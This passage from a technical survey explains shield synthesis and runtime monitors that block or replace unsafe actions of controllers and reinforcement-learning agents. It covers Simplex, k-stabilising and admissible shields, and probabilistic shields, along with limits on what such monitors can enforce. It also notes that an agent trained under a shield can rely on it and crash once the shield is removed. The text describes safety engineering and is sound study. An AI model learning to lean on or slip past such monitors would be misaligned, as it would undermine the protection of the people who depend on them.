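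Control engineers arrived at a similar method independently. In the 1980s, Peter Ramadge and Murray Wonham developed *supervisory control* for plants whose behaviour consists of separate events, such as a machine starting a job or breaking down. A supervisor can prevent *controllable* events, such as the start of a job, but not *uncontrollable* ones, such as a breakdown. The method starts with a model of everything the plant can do and removes controllable events until no sequence of uncontrollable ones can cause a violation. Pnueli credits Ramadge and Wonham with showing that this takes only linear time for a safety requirement. The supervisor can let an operator or another program choose among the permitted events.

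### GR(1) and robot missions

Safety is seldom enough, because a cart that never moves also never crashes. In 2006, Nir Piterman, Pnueli and Yaniv Sa'ar presented a practical synthesis method for a part of LTL that includes many liveness requirements. This fragment, *generalised reactivity of rank 1* or GR(1), has formulas of the form

(GF *p*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *p*ₘ) → (GF *q*₁ ∧ … ∧ GF *q*ₙ)

where GF *p* means that *p* holds infinitely often. The left side lists assumptions about the environment and the right side lists guarantees by the system. A GR(1) specification can also restrict the initial states and the steps that each side may take, which covers safety requirements.

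Pnueli illustrates the need for assumptions with an arbiter that shares one resource between two clients. The arbiter must never grant the resource to both at once, and it must respond to each client's requests. No arbiter can do this if a client may keep the resource forever. Once the specification assumes that clients give the resource back, the algorithm produces a working arbiter.

Bloem and colleagues solve a GR(1) game with *N* states in a number of operations proportional to *mnN*². Each operation computes all the predecessors of a set of states, typically with BDDs, and can be slow. Each added true-or-false variable also doubles *N*, so *Fully Generalized Reactivity(1) Synthesis* (2024) describes the improvement as one from doubly to singly exponential in the number of propositions. It also extends the method to specifications in which a few requirements fall outside GR(1). *Spectra*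 (2019) states that GR(1) covers most of the well-known patterns of LTL requirements, and *Learning to adapt GR(1) specifications through degradation* (2026) reports that it remains one of the most widely used fragments.

Bloem and colleagues mainly tested synthesis on an arbiter for AMBA, a standard by the chip designer ARM for connecting the parts of a chip. Synthesis took a few seconds for two devices competing for the connection, about an hour and a half for ten, and 21 hours for twelve. The circuit for ten devices was about a hundred times larger than a handwritten one, whose size hardly depended on the number of devices. The arbiter is a small but real industrial design, and the results suggest that synthesis suits small control circuits better than whole chips.

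Hadas Kress-Gazit and colleagues used the same algorithm for robots. They divided the robot's surroundings into regions. The synthesised controller uses sensor readings to choose which region the robot enters next, and continuous controllers move it there. One of their examples is a car that searches for a parking space on its own.

*Shield Synthesis for AI* (Könighofer, 2019) gives the example of a robot that must visit places R and S again and again, but if S is blocked, must go to C until S is free. The guarantee GF *S* is too strong, even with the assumption that S is free infinitely often, because somebody could block S whenever the robot comes near and clear it once the robot has left for C. The weaker guarantee GF (*S* ∨ *blocked*) avoids this problem, but if S is blocked now and then, it allows the robot never to visit S.

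### Why complete specifications are hard to write

A synthesis algorithm can return any controller that satisfies the specification, however strange. Adding F (*d* = 0) to the cart's safety requirement makes the cart reach the wall, but allows it to wait a million steps first. A person programming a controller by hand avoids such behaviour without thinking about it, but a specification has to rule it out explicitly.

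Bloem and colleagues ran into this problem with AMBA. ARM's standard does not require that every device gets its turn, so they had to add that requirement. Otherwise, the arbiter would not have to serve any device. The standard also left many other points undefined, which led to long discussions about what the arbiter should allow. The researchers had to invent extra signals to express some of the requirements, and ARM's help desk found errors in an early version of the specification. Still, the finished specification was short and readable, and the researchers doubt that they could have made it complete and consistent without the synthesis algorithm, which exposed mistakes quickly.

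Some requirements, such as "as soon as possible", are a matter of degree and are neither true nor false of a single run. Algorithms that can handle them need more computation. The assumptions also have to be right, because if the environment violates one of them, the controller satisfies a GR(1) formula vacuously and may behave arbitrarily. If a robot's controller relies on doors eventually opening, the robot could lose all its liveness guarantees because of one jammed door. Members of the same group later developed algorithms that behave more reasonably in such cases.

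In their paper on shields, Bloem and colleagues conclude that writing a complete specification can be as hard as building the system itself. Run-time enforcement needs a specification of only the most important requirements, because an existing program supplies the rest of the behaviour.

### Monitors that halt, edit or delay

Research on enforcement began in computer security, where people often have to run programs they do not trust. Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, described monitors that track a program's actions with an automaton and terminate the program when it is about to break a rule. For the rule that a program must not send messages after reading a file, the automaton needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read". The second state has no transition for sending, so the monitor terminates the program if it tries to send a message after reading a file.

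Schneider proved that such monitors can enforce only safety properties, because they have to evaluate a run without knowing how it will continue. Some safety properties are also beyond them. For example, a monitor cannot enforce "nobody waits for a resource longer than a fixed number of seconds" by terminating the program, because time keeps passing after the program stops.

*Edit automata* can also suppress actions and insert new ones. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2003) introduced them in *Edit Automata* and judge a monitor by two criteria. It is *sound* if its output always satisfies the requirement, and *transparent* if it preserves the meaning of every run that was already correct. In one of their examples, customers at a market may take apples and pay for them in either order. If a customer takes apples first, the monitor holds back this action until the customer pays, then releases both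 actions together. If the customer does something else instead of paying, the monitor issues a warning and stops the transaction.

Edit automata can enforce any property of finite runs by suppressing every action until the run so far is correct and then inserting the stored actions. However, some applications need each action to take effect before they can continue. Ligatti and colleagues prove that if the monitor has to pass on every action of a correct run immediately, and the program may act in any order, edit automata can enforce only safety properties.

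*What can you verify and Enforce at Runtime?* (Falcone, Fernandez and Mounier, 2011) studies monitors that can store events and output them later. If every request must receive a grant, such a monitor can store the request until the grant arrives and then output both. This works for *response* properties, which an endless run satisfies if it is correct at infinitely many points. The monitor can release its stored events at each of these points.

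None of these monitors suits a controller that has to produce an output at every step. Suppose the cart keeps its speed when it gets no command, and at (2, 2) its controller commands speed 3, which would cause an immediate crash. If the monitor terminates the controller, suppresses the command or stores it for later, the cart rolls on to (0, 2) and crashes at the next step. Inserting a brake command helps only if that command replaces the original, because the cart carries out exactly one command per step.

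The monitor also has to act early enough. A monitor that checks only one step ahead would let the cart hold its speed at (2, 2), the same mistake the faulty controller made. In security, a monitor can usually wait until the last moment because termination is safe, but a monitor for the cart needs the winning region to determine when to intervene.

Schneider saw no obstacle to using his automata in safety-critical systems, and he considered replacing a forbidden step with an acceptable one. But he noted that some requirements leave no acceptable step, and his automata do not look ahead to avoid such situations. Bloem and colleagues rejected all three kinds of monitor for hardware, because there a monitor must correct the circuit's output in the same clock cycle, without halting the circuit, adding or deleting steps, or knowing future inputs.

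### Simplex

Control engineers already had a way to intervene in time. The *Simplex architecture*, which Lui Sha and colleagues developed in the 1990s, has three components. An *advanced controller* normally runs the machine and may be too complicated to verify. A simpler *baseline controller* keeps the machine safe. A *decision module* switches from the advanced controller to the baseline controller when necessary. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) explains that in the traditional design, engineers certify the baseline controller and the decision module in advance.

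The decision module has to switch while the baseline controller can still prevent a violation. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *recoverable* if it belongs to a set of acceptable states that the system never leaves once the baseline controller takes over. For a cart whose baseline controller always brakes as hard as possible, the recoverable states are the 20 in the winning region. If switching takes one step, during which the cart holds its speed, only 14 states are recoverable. Recoverable states always lie in the winning region, but they may cover much less of it if the baseline controller is cautious or slow.

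The Boeing 777 uses this idea. According to *Certified Control* (2021), its main flight controller is complex and highly optimised, while a secondary one uses the control laws of the older 747 and keeps the aircraft within the limits of that simpler design. Auto GCAS, which prevents fighter aircraft from flying into the ground, has an even simpler fallback. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) describes it as a fixed manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls up. The research car at KTH had a similar structure, with a checked supervisor that could switch to a planner for stopping at the roadside.

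Proving that a baseline controller is safe can be difficult when it must also perform well. *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues, 2021) replaces this proof with checks during operation. The decision module accepts a new command only if it has a checked plan for staying safe afterwards. Otherwise, it continues with the last plan that passed. On the cart, it could accept speed 2 at (4, 1) because braking to speeds 1 and 0 would then stop the cart one cell from the wall. If the controller commanded speed 2 again at (2, 2), the module would reject the command and carry out the stored plan. Mehmood and colleagues applied the method to groups of robots and to F-16 aircraft with neural-network controllers, which occasionally issued unsafe commands, and proved that the architecture prevents collisions despite such commands.

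Simplex protects against faults in the advanced controller, but *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) points out that the guarantee fails if the baseline controller or the decision module does not run correctly in every control cycle, for example because the operating system has crashed.

Someone also has to design the baseline controller. Hard braking is an obvious choice for a cart on an empty track, but many machines have no obvious fallback. Switching to a fallback can also interrupt useful work that was safe. Solving a safety game gives the safe outputs for every state in the winning region, so a monitor could replace the main controller's output only when it is not one of them.

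## Building a shield

Bloem, Könighofer, Könighofer and Wang developed such a monitor in 2015 and called it a shield. They intended it for designs that are too complex to verify but have only a few critical properties. They leave the design unchanged and add a small component that reads its inputs and outputs and replaces a wrong output within the same step. They compute this component from the critical properties alone, so the method also works for a part from another company that keeps its source code secret. It could simplify certification too, because an authority would have to examine only the shield, or the program that computes shields.

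A shield has to meet two conditions. *Correctness* means that every design satisfies the properties once the shield is attached. *Minimum interference* means that the shield changes an output only if a violation would otherwise become unavoidable, and then as little as possible. Without the second condition, a shield for a traffic crossing could keep all the lights red. The design presumably does many useful things that nobody wrote down as properties, and the shield should preserve them.

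### A traffic light with two planted bugs

Bloem and colleagues explain their method with a crossing between a highway and a farm road. A sensor tells the traffic light controller when an emergency vehicle is approaching. The real controller may be complicated, with timers and sensors for waiting cars, but three properties are critical:

- The two roads never have green at the same time.
- When an emergency vehicle is approaching, both roads have red.
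- Green never passes from one road to the other without a step in which both have red.

The first two properties concern single steps, so a shield for them needs no memory and can be built from three logic gates. It gives the highway a green light if the controller does and no emergency vehicle is approaching. It gives the farm road a green light if the controller does, no emergency vehicle is approaching, and the controller has not also given the highway a green light.

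The third property requires memory, which makes it harder to choose a correction. Suppose the farm road has green and the controller turns both lights green. The shield can keep the farm road green or turn both lights red. Both corrections are safe, but the shield has no access to the controller's internal state, so it cannot determine which one fits what the controller will do next. Bloem and colleagues have the shield track both possibilities and record a second violation only if a later output fits neither, a principle they call "innocent until proved guilty". For example, if the controller then gives only the highway green, the shield lets this through because it is legal after a step with two red lights.

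The shield was tested on a textbook traffic-light controller with two planted bugs. The first bug makes the green light switch directly from the farm road to the highway if the last car leaves the farm road at the wrong moment. The second makes the controller turn only the highway light red when an emergency vehicle approaches.

| Step | Emergency vehicle | Controller (highway, farm road) | Shield (highway, farm road) |
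|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | no | red, green | red, green |
| 7 | no | green, red | **red, red** |
| 8 | no | green, red | green, red |
| 11 | no | red, red | red, red |
| 12 | yes | red, green | **red, red** |
| 13 | no | red, red | red, red |

At step 7, the shield could also have kept the farm road green. But the controller had already moved on to green for the highway, so the shield would have had to correct it again at step 8. With two red lights, a single correction is enough.

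### The construction in five steps

A *k-stabilising* shield may deviate from the design for at most *k* steps in a row after each violation, counting the step of the violation. Bloem and colleagues assume that violations are rare. If a second violation occurs during this recovery period, the shield enters a fail-safe mode, in which it still enforces the properties but no longer limits its deviations from the design. A 1-stabilising shield, like the one for the traffic light, never enters this mode.

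The algorithm starts with *k* = 1 and proceeds as follows:

1. It builds a *violation monitor*. It translates the properties into an automaton and computes the winning region. The monitor registers a violation as soon as the design leaves this region, which may be several steps before anything bad happens. From then on, it follows every state that a correct output could have led to, so each state of the monitor is a set of automaton states. Six such sets can occur for the traffic light. A counter, which starts at *k* after a violation and falls by one per step, measures the recovery period.
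2. It builds a *validity monitor* for properties that somebody has already proved for the design. If the design breaks one of these after all, the shield may do anything from then on. This freedom can make the shield smaller.
3. It builds a *deviation monitor* with two states, which records whether the shield's last output differed from the design's.
4. It combines the three monitors with an automaton that checks the shield's own outputs. The result is a safety game in which the opponent chooses both the inputs and the design's outputs, because the shield has to work with any design. The shield loses if its outputs violate a property or if it deviates outside a recovery period.
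5. It solves the game. A winning strategy is the shield. If there is none, the algorithm raises *k* by one and tries again.

Let *r* be the number of states of the automaton for the properties to enforce, and *v* the number for the properties already proved. The running time is at most proportional to

*k*² × (2ʳ)² × *v*⁴ × *r*²

The bound does not depend on the size of the design. It is exponential because the violation monitor tracks sets of states, and *r* states can form 2ʳ different sets. The game can have a step between any two of its states, so counting the steps can square this number. Each additional property can also multiply *r*, because the automaton for several properties is the product of their separate automata.

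Bloem and colleagues measured how long it took to synthesize shields for the AMBA bus arbiter, a circuit that synthesis researchers had earlier built from a complete specification. They built shields to enforce larger and larger sets of the arbiter's safety guarantees and limited each run to an hour.

| Guarantees | States of the automaton | Output signals | Smallest *k* | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
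| 1, 2, 3 | 12 | 3 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |
| 1, 2, 4 | 8 | 6 | 2 | 7.8 seconds |
| 1, 3, 4 | 15 | 5 | 2 | 65 seconds |
| 1, 2, 3, 5 | 18 | 4 | 2 | 242 seconds |
| 1, 2, 4, 5 | 12 | 7 | none found | over an hour |
| 2, 3, 4 | 17 | 6 | none found | over an hour |
| 1, 3, 4, 5 | 23 | 6 | none found | over an hour |

The time needed to build a shield depends on how many possibilities remain after an error, since the shield has to follow all of them. The number of states is a poor predictor of this time. Two of the sets have 12 states each, but one took a tenth of a second and the other more than an hour. In another test, the requirement that an event occur within 256 steps gave an automaton with 259 states, and the tool built a shield in 33 seconds. A more complicated requirement with a deadline of 16 steps gave only 18 states, but the tool took 377 seconds and produced a circuit with 13,140 gates.

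The arbiter also shows a side effect of shielding a design that doesn't account for its shield. One guarantee forbids starting a new transfer before a four-unit transfer has ended. Bloem and colleagues planted a bug that made the arbiter count one unit too many and start the next transfer too early. The shield blocked that transfer, but the arbiter continued as if it were under way and started no other until it would have ended, so the connection was safe but idle for several steps.

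### When no fixed limit works

For some properties, no value of *k* is large enough. Suppose a transmitter has to choose channel A or B in its first step and keep it for ever, but its first output is invalid. The shield has to pick a channel, and whichever it picks, the transmitter may use the other from then on. A single error can therefore force the shield to deviate for ever. The 2015 algorithm cannot detect such cases and keeps raising *k*.

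This was the problem with the three sets of guarantees in the last rows of the table. In a longer paper of 2017, Bettina Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues showed that no *k*-stabilising shield exists for any of them, so more computing time would not have helped. They instead used *admissible* shields, which Laura Humphrey, Bettina Könighofer and others had proposed in 2016. An admissible shield ends the deviation in the fewest possible steps when it can guarantee an end. Otherwise, it picks the correction that will end the deviation soonest if the design's later outputs allow it. It always enforces the safety properties and gives up only the guarantee of a quick recovery. The new tool found admissible shields for the three sets in 45, 98 and 432 seconds.

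The 2017 paper also covers liveness. A shield that interferes as little as possible cannot enforce a liveness property, because the required event could always still happen later, so the shield would wait forever. A shield can also break a liveness property that the design satisfies. In one example, an arbiter grants two resources at once whenever it receives a request, although it may grant only one. A shield that always cancels the grant of the first resource makes the arbiter safe, but then nobody ever gets that resource. Bloem and colleagues therefore add a condition to the game that if the design satisfies certain liveness properties, the shielded design must satisfy them too. This makes the game harder to solve.

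All these shields correct an output after the design has produced it. For human operators, the shield in the 2017 paper instead lists the safe choices before the operator picks one. In the paper's example, an operator directs a drone from waypoint to waypoint under rules such as leaving a restricted zone within two steps and returning to land when the battery is low. If the drone has already spent two steps in the zone, the shield disables the waypoints that would keep it there. It also displays the smallest set of rules that makes a choice unsafe, because operators are more likely to accept a restriction when they are given a reason. Building such a shield took at most 12.5 seconds for the combinations of rules that the researchers timed.

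### Shields for agents that learn

In *reinforcement learning*, a program called an *agent* learns a policy by trial and error. At each step, the agent observes the state, chooses an action and receives a *reward*, a number that measures how good the result was. Over many attempts, called *episodes*, it adjusts its policy to collect more reward. The environment is an MDP whose probabilities the agent doesn't know. Q-learning, a common algorithm, estimates how much reward will follow each action in each state and usually chooses the action with the highest estimate.

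Designers can attach a negative reward to crashes, but then the agent has to crash before it learns to avoid them. It also has to keep trying unfamiliar actions, some of which may be dangerous. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues used a shield to rule out unsafe actions during and after training. The paper appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2018.

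Whether an action is safe depends on what the surroundings can do next, so the shield needs a model of them. Alshiekh and colleagues use an abstraction that describes what may follow each action but contains no probabilities. It can be very coarse as long as it is sound.

One example is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. When the valve is open, 1 to 2 litres flow in per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out whether the valve is open or closed. The tank must never overflow or run dry, and the valve must stay in each position for at least three seconds. The agent's task is to save energy, but it isn't told how the energy needed for heating depends on the water level. The rule about the valve gives an automaton with 6 states and the abstraction distinguishes 100 levels, so the safety game has 600 states, plus one for failure and one for behaviour outside the abstraction. Its solution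 prevents the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds of full inflow could add 6 litres. It also prevents the agent from closing the valve at 3 litres, because the tank could be empty three seconds later.

A *pre-shield* gives the agent a list of allowed actions before it chooses. A *post-shield* lets the agent choose first and replaces the action if it is unsafe. Both allow an action exactly when the next state is certain to lie in the same winning region. This is much simpler than the 2015 construction. The agent sees the real state after every step, including the effect of any correction, so the shield doesn't have to track the different ways to interpret an unsafe action.

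A pre-shield requires an agent that can choose from a changing list of actions, while a post-shield works with any agent, even one that has finished training and has no information about the shield. Alshiekh and colleagues suggest that the agent submit several actions in order of preference, so that the shield can pick the first safe one.

An agent can still learn well with a shield. The surroundings and the shield together form another MDP, so any algorithm that is certain to find the best policy for an ordinary MDP will also find the best policy that the shield permits. For this to hold, the agent must observe the shield's state as well as the state of the surroundings, unless the state of the surroundings determines the shield's. In the water tank, for example, the agent has to know how long ago the valve moved. Also, if a post-shield picks an action that the agent did not propose, it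 must use a rule that may be random but does not change over time. Agents based on large neural networks usually have no guarantee of finding the best policy, even without a shield.

Every shield for which Alshiekh and colleagues report a computing time took seconds or less to compute. A simulated car learned to drive around a block with a shield that received only information about which sides had a wall nearby. It never crashed, while the car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. The shielded car also learned faster, as did the shielded agent for the water tank. In the video game Seaquest, the shield made the submarine surface before its oxygen ran out and left the score about the same. The published version added a maze based on Pac-Man. The shield for the maze took less than 7 seconds to compute, and the agent cleared the maze from the first episode.

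One experiment compared shielding with large penalties for unsafe actions. A robot on a 9 × 9 grid had to visit several places in order without hitting a wall. An unshielded agent with a large penalty still performed some unsafe actions, and it never reached the shielded agent's reward. The penalty probably made it too cautious. In the grid experiments, though, the researchers gave the shield an exact model of the surroundings, so the results provide little evidence of how much a coarse abstraction would restrict the agent.

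### The cart with a shield

The faulty controller for the cart always takes the highest speed that avoids a crash in the next step. Without a shield, the cart crashes on the fourth step. The table shows what happens with a shield based on the 20 winning states.

| State | Speeds a pre-shield would list | Controller's command | Speed after the post-shield |
|---|---|---|---|
| (5, 0) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
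| (4, 1) | 0, 1, 2 | 2 | 2 |
| (2, 2) | 1 | 2 | **1** |
| (1, 1) | 0, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The shield overrides the controller once, at (2, 2), and the cart stops at the wall. The cart behaves exactly as it did under the corrected controller, but nobody had to find or repair the fault. The same shield works for any other controller, including one that picks speeds at random.

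A more cautious model makes the shield intervene more. If the model allows the cart to skid once, only 14 states are winning before the skid. Since (2, 2) is no longer one of them, the shield has to intervene at (4, 1). If it always substitutes the nearest allowed speed, the cart moves forward at speed 1, with a correction at every step, and stops at (1, 0). The controller still selects speed 1 there, but as long as the floor stays dry, the shield blocks it and the cart never reaches the wall, because a cart that arrived there at speed 1 would crash if it then skidded.

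### Time, numbers and several agents

The constructions so far assume that signals are either true or false and that time passes in steps. Many machines fit neither assumption, and researchers have extended shields in several ways.

Bloem, Kim Larsen and others built shields from timed automata in 2020. Such a shield can enforce real-time deadlines and guarantee how soon it will hand control back, but the game becomes harder to solve with each added clock. The researchers tested the method on a platoon of simulated cars that learned to drive.

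Real-valued signals cause a less obvious problem, which *Shield Synthesis for Real*, by Wu, Wang and colleagues, demonstrates with an engine controller. The error in the air-fuel mixture must stay below 0.2 in one mode and below 0.02 in another. An ordinary shield treats "below 0.2" and "below 0.02" as unrelated propositions, so it may require an error that is below 0.02 but not below 0.2, which is impossible. Wu and colleagues add two automata to the game. One removes impossible combinations from the shield's outputs. The other rules them out as inputs, so that the algorithm doesn't have to handle them.

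The shield must then find actual numbers. Any error between −0.2 and 0.2 would satisfy the first requirement, but a value that jumps around within this range could be bad for the engine. Wu and colleagues first predict a value from the signal's recent course and check whether it is allowed. If it is not, a solver calculates one that is both correct and smooth. Every correction therefore requires some arithmetic, whereas the original kind of shield only looked up an answer.

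*Shield Synthesis for LTL Modulo Theories* (Rodríguez, Amir and colleagues, 2025) allows numbers in the temporal formulas themselves. In its example, the surroundings choose a whole number *x* at each step and the agent answers with *y*. If *x* is below 10, the next *y* must be above 9. If *x* is 10 or more, *y* must not exceed it. Suppose *x* is first 5 and then 10, and the agent answers the 10 with 11. The shield replaces 11 with 10, the only number that satisfies both rules. To build the shield, an algorithm translates the formula into one with only true-or-false propositions, which has a solution exactly when the original does. This works only for formulas whose arithmetic is of a kind in which an algorithm can decide the questions that come up.

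Rodríguez and colleagues offer two ways to build a shield. The simpler one synthesises a single safe controller and compares the agent's output with the controller's. If the two outputs make different statements true, the shield overrides the agent's output, even if it was safe. The other uses the whole winning region and overrides only outputs that would leave it, so it is less intrusive but has to compute and store much more.

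An exact game is usually infeasible for hybrid systems. In 2023, Asger Horn Brorholt and others divided the continuous states into small cells, simulated each action from several points in every cell to see where it could lead, and solved the game on the cells. Because a simulation can miss a possible step, this method does not prove that a shield is safe, though the shields performed well in large numbers of test runs.

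The number of joint actions grows exponentially with the number of agents. Ten carts that can each choose among three speeds have 59,049 joint actions at every step. Ingy ElSayed-Aly and others compared two solutions in 2021. A single shield for all agents can check every combination, but it soon becomes too large to compute. Several shields that each monitor one part of the area scale better. However, a shield that has no information about what is about to arrive from a neighboring part may have to block moves that a central shield would allow.

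### What to do instead of the unsafe action

At (2, 2), the shielded cart has only one safe speed, but other states often have several, and the winning region does not rank them. The basic post-shield of Alshiekh and colleagues uses an arbitrary fixed choice, which is safe but may be useless for the task. If the agent ranks its actions, the shield can follow that ranking. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) points out that with Q-learning it is easy to take the allowed action with the highest estimated value. For continuous actions such as steering angles, *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs* (2026) suggests taking the safe action nearest to the one the agent chose.

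The allowed action nearest to the requested one is not always the best choice. Suppose a controller requests speed 2 at (1, 1). The shield can replace this with speed 1, the nearest alternative, or speed 0. Both are safe if the brake is reliable. If it fails one time in ten, as in the earlier example, speed 1 is ten times as likely as speed 0 to end in a crash. A designer who is unsure of the model has a good reason to prefer the more cautious action, even if the agent then takes longer to finish its task.

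### Training with the shield or without it

If the agent learns on a real machine, the shield has to be in place from the start. In a simulator, crashes do no damage, so the designer can add the shield after training. But the agent has then learned to act without the shield, and each correction may take it into situations it has rarely practised. Brorholt and colleagues compared the two approaches and got better results when the agent trained with the shield.

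An agent that trains with a shield can come to depend on it. When a post-shield replaces an action, the designer can give the original action the reward earned by the replacement. On the cart, the agent selects speed 2 at (2, 2), the shield changes this to 1, and the cart stops safely. The agent is then rewarded for selecting speed 2. Because both commands have the same effect under the shield, the agent does not learn to prefer the safe one, and the same policy drives the cart into the wall when the shield is removed.

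The other option is to penalize the agent for every corrected action. This teaches it to avoid such actions, but Alshiekh and colleagues stress that some may remain in the final policy. The penalties can also make the agent worse at its task. On a 15 × 9 grid with a moving opponent, only an agent that ranked three actions and received no penalties found the best path. A pre-shield removes the need to choose a reward for corrected actions, but the agent then never tries unsafe actions and learns nothing about them. If somebody removes the shield, the agent still has only its initial estimates for those actions.

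The shield therefore has to stay on after training in all these cases. Designers can count its corrections to see how much the agent relies on it, and test the agent in a simulator with the shield off. If the shield fails, an agent that still needs many corrections may be more dangerous than one that learned to avoid crashes on its own.

For most builders, modeling the surroundings takes the most effort. Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for such a model the main downside of their approach, and consider it unavoidable wherever the safety of an action depends on the situation. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that few people who work on reinforcement learning use shields, because building the models takes knowledge of formal methods and a lot of effort.

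## Shields when outcomes are uncertain

The shields described so far permit an action only if the system can still avoid a violation whatever happens next. This works for a cart with a reliable brake. If the brake fails one time in ten, as in the earlier example, it could fail every time, and a classical shield must guard against this even though it is very unlikely. Only the six states in which the cart stands still are then winning, so the shield keeps the cart at (5, 0) forever. But if the cart speeds up once and then keeps trying to brake, it crashes only if the brake fails five times in a row, which has a probability of 1 in 100,000.

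Most machines have some small chance of failure at every step, so a classical shield built from a complete model would block nearly everything they do. Designers can leave the unlikely failures out of the model, but then the shield's guarantee doesn't cover them. A *probabilistic shield* uses the probabilities of failure to permit actions whose risk is small enough.

### Blocking the riskiest actions

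The *risk* of an action is the lowest probability of a later violation that any policy can achieve after the agent takes that action. A model checker already computes this for each action when it calculates the lowest crash probability in a Markov decision process (MDP). The simplest shield blocks all actions whose risk exceeds an absolute threshold. The table shows some risks for the cart with the failing brake. With a threshold of 0.05, the shield blocks the actions in bold.

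| State | Brake | Hold speed | Speed up |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 1) | 0.00001 | 0.0001 | **0.109** |
| (2, 1) | 0.001 | 0.01 | **1** |
| (1, 1) | 0.01 | **0.1** | **1** |
| (0, 1) | **0.1** | **1** | **1** |

At (4, 1), speeding up leads to (2, 2), where one brake failure makes a crash unavoidable. Holding the speed leads to (3, 1), where the cart can still attempt to brake four times. The faulty controller from earlier sections, which always takes the highest speed that avoids an immediate crash, would certainly hit the wall without a shield. With this shield, it rolls forward at speed 1 and has to brake at (1, 1), so its risk of crashing falls to 0.01.

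At (0, 1), even the risk of braking exceeds the threshold. The cart gets there only if the brake has already failed at (1, 1), but the shield still has to permit an action. The usual fallback is to permit the least risky one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, published by Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues in 2018, avoids this problem with a relative threshold. The shield blocks an action if its risk, multiplied by a number *δ* between 0 and 1, is greater than the risk of the safest action available. With *δ* = 0.1, the agent may take up to ten times the smallest possible risk. The safest action always passes, so the agent always has an action it can take. But at (5, 0) the safest action is to stand still, which has a risk of 0. For any *δ* above 0, the shield then blocks every action that carries some risk, so the cart never sets off.

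Jansen and colleagues also considered an absolute threshold on a more pessimistic risk, which assumes that the agent makes the worst possible choices afterwards. Such a threshold would limit the danger of a whole run, but it can leave the agent with no permitted action. In the cart example, it would permit no action, because even a cart standing still could later speed up and hit the wall.

They tested the relative threshold on the video game Pac-Man, in which the player collects dots in a maze while being chased by ghosts. The dots affect the score but not the danger, so the researchers left them out of the shield's model, which reduced about 10⁵⁰ states to about 10¹² for one maze. The researchers estimated the ghosts' behaviour from observations in small mazes and computed the risk from each ghost separately. They looked only ten steps ahead, because over long periods a violation is often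 certain and errors in the estimated model build up.

| Maze | Ghosts | Average score without and with shield | Games won without and with shield | Time to compute shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 × 7 | 1 | −360, 535 | 4%, 84% | 10 minutes |
| 17 × 6 | 2 | −196, 254 | 4%, 40% | 18 minutes |
| 17 × 10 | 3 | −221, −41 | 1%, 7% | 1 hour |
| 27 × 25 | 4 | −129, 340 | 0%, 0% | 5.5 hours |

Three or four ghosts can encircle the player, and a shield that looks ten steps ahead reacts too late to prevent this. In a second experiment, a forklift truck had to fetch packages from a warehouse without hitting other trucks. Shielding the two crossings nearest the exit raised the truck's success rate from 16% to 31%, and shielding the nearest eight raised it to 71%. Shielding more crossings helped very little. The agents in both experiments were simple even for 2018. They based their choices on three to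 five features, such as the distance to the nearest dot, and trained for 300 episodes. A better agent would probably have gained less from the shield.

### Why a limit on each action is not enough

The risk of an action is calculated on the assumption that the agent behaves as safely as possible afterwards. An agent that keeps taking permitted risks violates this assumption. Suppose somebody carries the shielded cart back to its starting point after every trip. Each trip can have a crash risk of 0.01, which makes the chance of at least one crash in 100 trips 63%, even though the shield permits actions with a risk above 0.05 only if the brake has already failed.

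A shield that limits the risk of each action to 0.2 can still let the overall crash probability exceed 0.2. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák et al., 2026) shows this with a three-step example. In each of the first two steps, the agent can either accept a 10% chance of crashing or avoid it. The third step always carries a 10% chance. Assuming the agent takes no avoidable risk afterwards, the risky choice in either of the first two steps has a risk of 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19, so the shield permits both. An agent that takes both crashes with probability 0.271.

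Ideally, a shield would keep the total crash probability within a set bound for every agent and never interfere with a policy that already respects the bound. A classical shield does both when the bound is 0. Heck and colleagues proved in May 2026 that, for any bound strictly between 0 and 1, no shield can do both in general, even if it takes account of the whole run so far.

Their proof needs only a small example. A coin toss sends a robot to room 1 or room 2. In each room, the robot can take a harmless action or one that certainly causes a crash. The bound is 0.5.

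| Policy | Room 1 | Room 2 | Crash probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | crash | harmless | 0.5 |
| B | harmless | crash | 0.5 |
| C | crash | crash | 1 |

Policies A and B stay within the bound, but C does not. A shield that keeps every policy within the bound and leaves A and B unchanged must change C in at least one of the rooms.

1. If it changes C's action in room 1, it also changes A's. Both policies reach room 1 in the same way and propose the same action there, so the shield has no information that could distinguish them.
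2. If it changes C's action in room 2, it also changes B's, for the same reason.

Either way, the shield interferes with a safe policy, which contradicts the assumption. Adding a first step that sometimes leads directly to a crash or to safety extends the argument to other bounds. Giving the shield more memory does not help, because whether the action in room 1 is acceptable depends on what the robot would have done in room 2, which it never enters on that run.

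### Optimistic, pessimistic and saturated shields

A shield therefore has to make an assumption about the rest of the policy. The *optimistic shield* of Heck and colleagues assumes that the agent would have taken the safest actions everywhere else. It starts with a risk budget equal to the bound minus the lowest achievable crash probability. For each choice, it subtracts the added risk, weighted by the probability of the run so far. In the three-step example, the budget is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. The first risky choice uses 0.09, leaving 0.01. The second would use another 0.9 × 0.09 = 0.081, so the shield blocks it.

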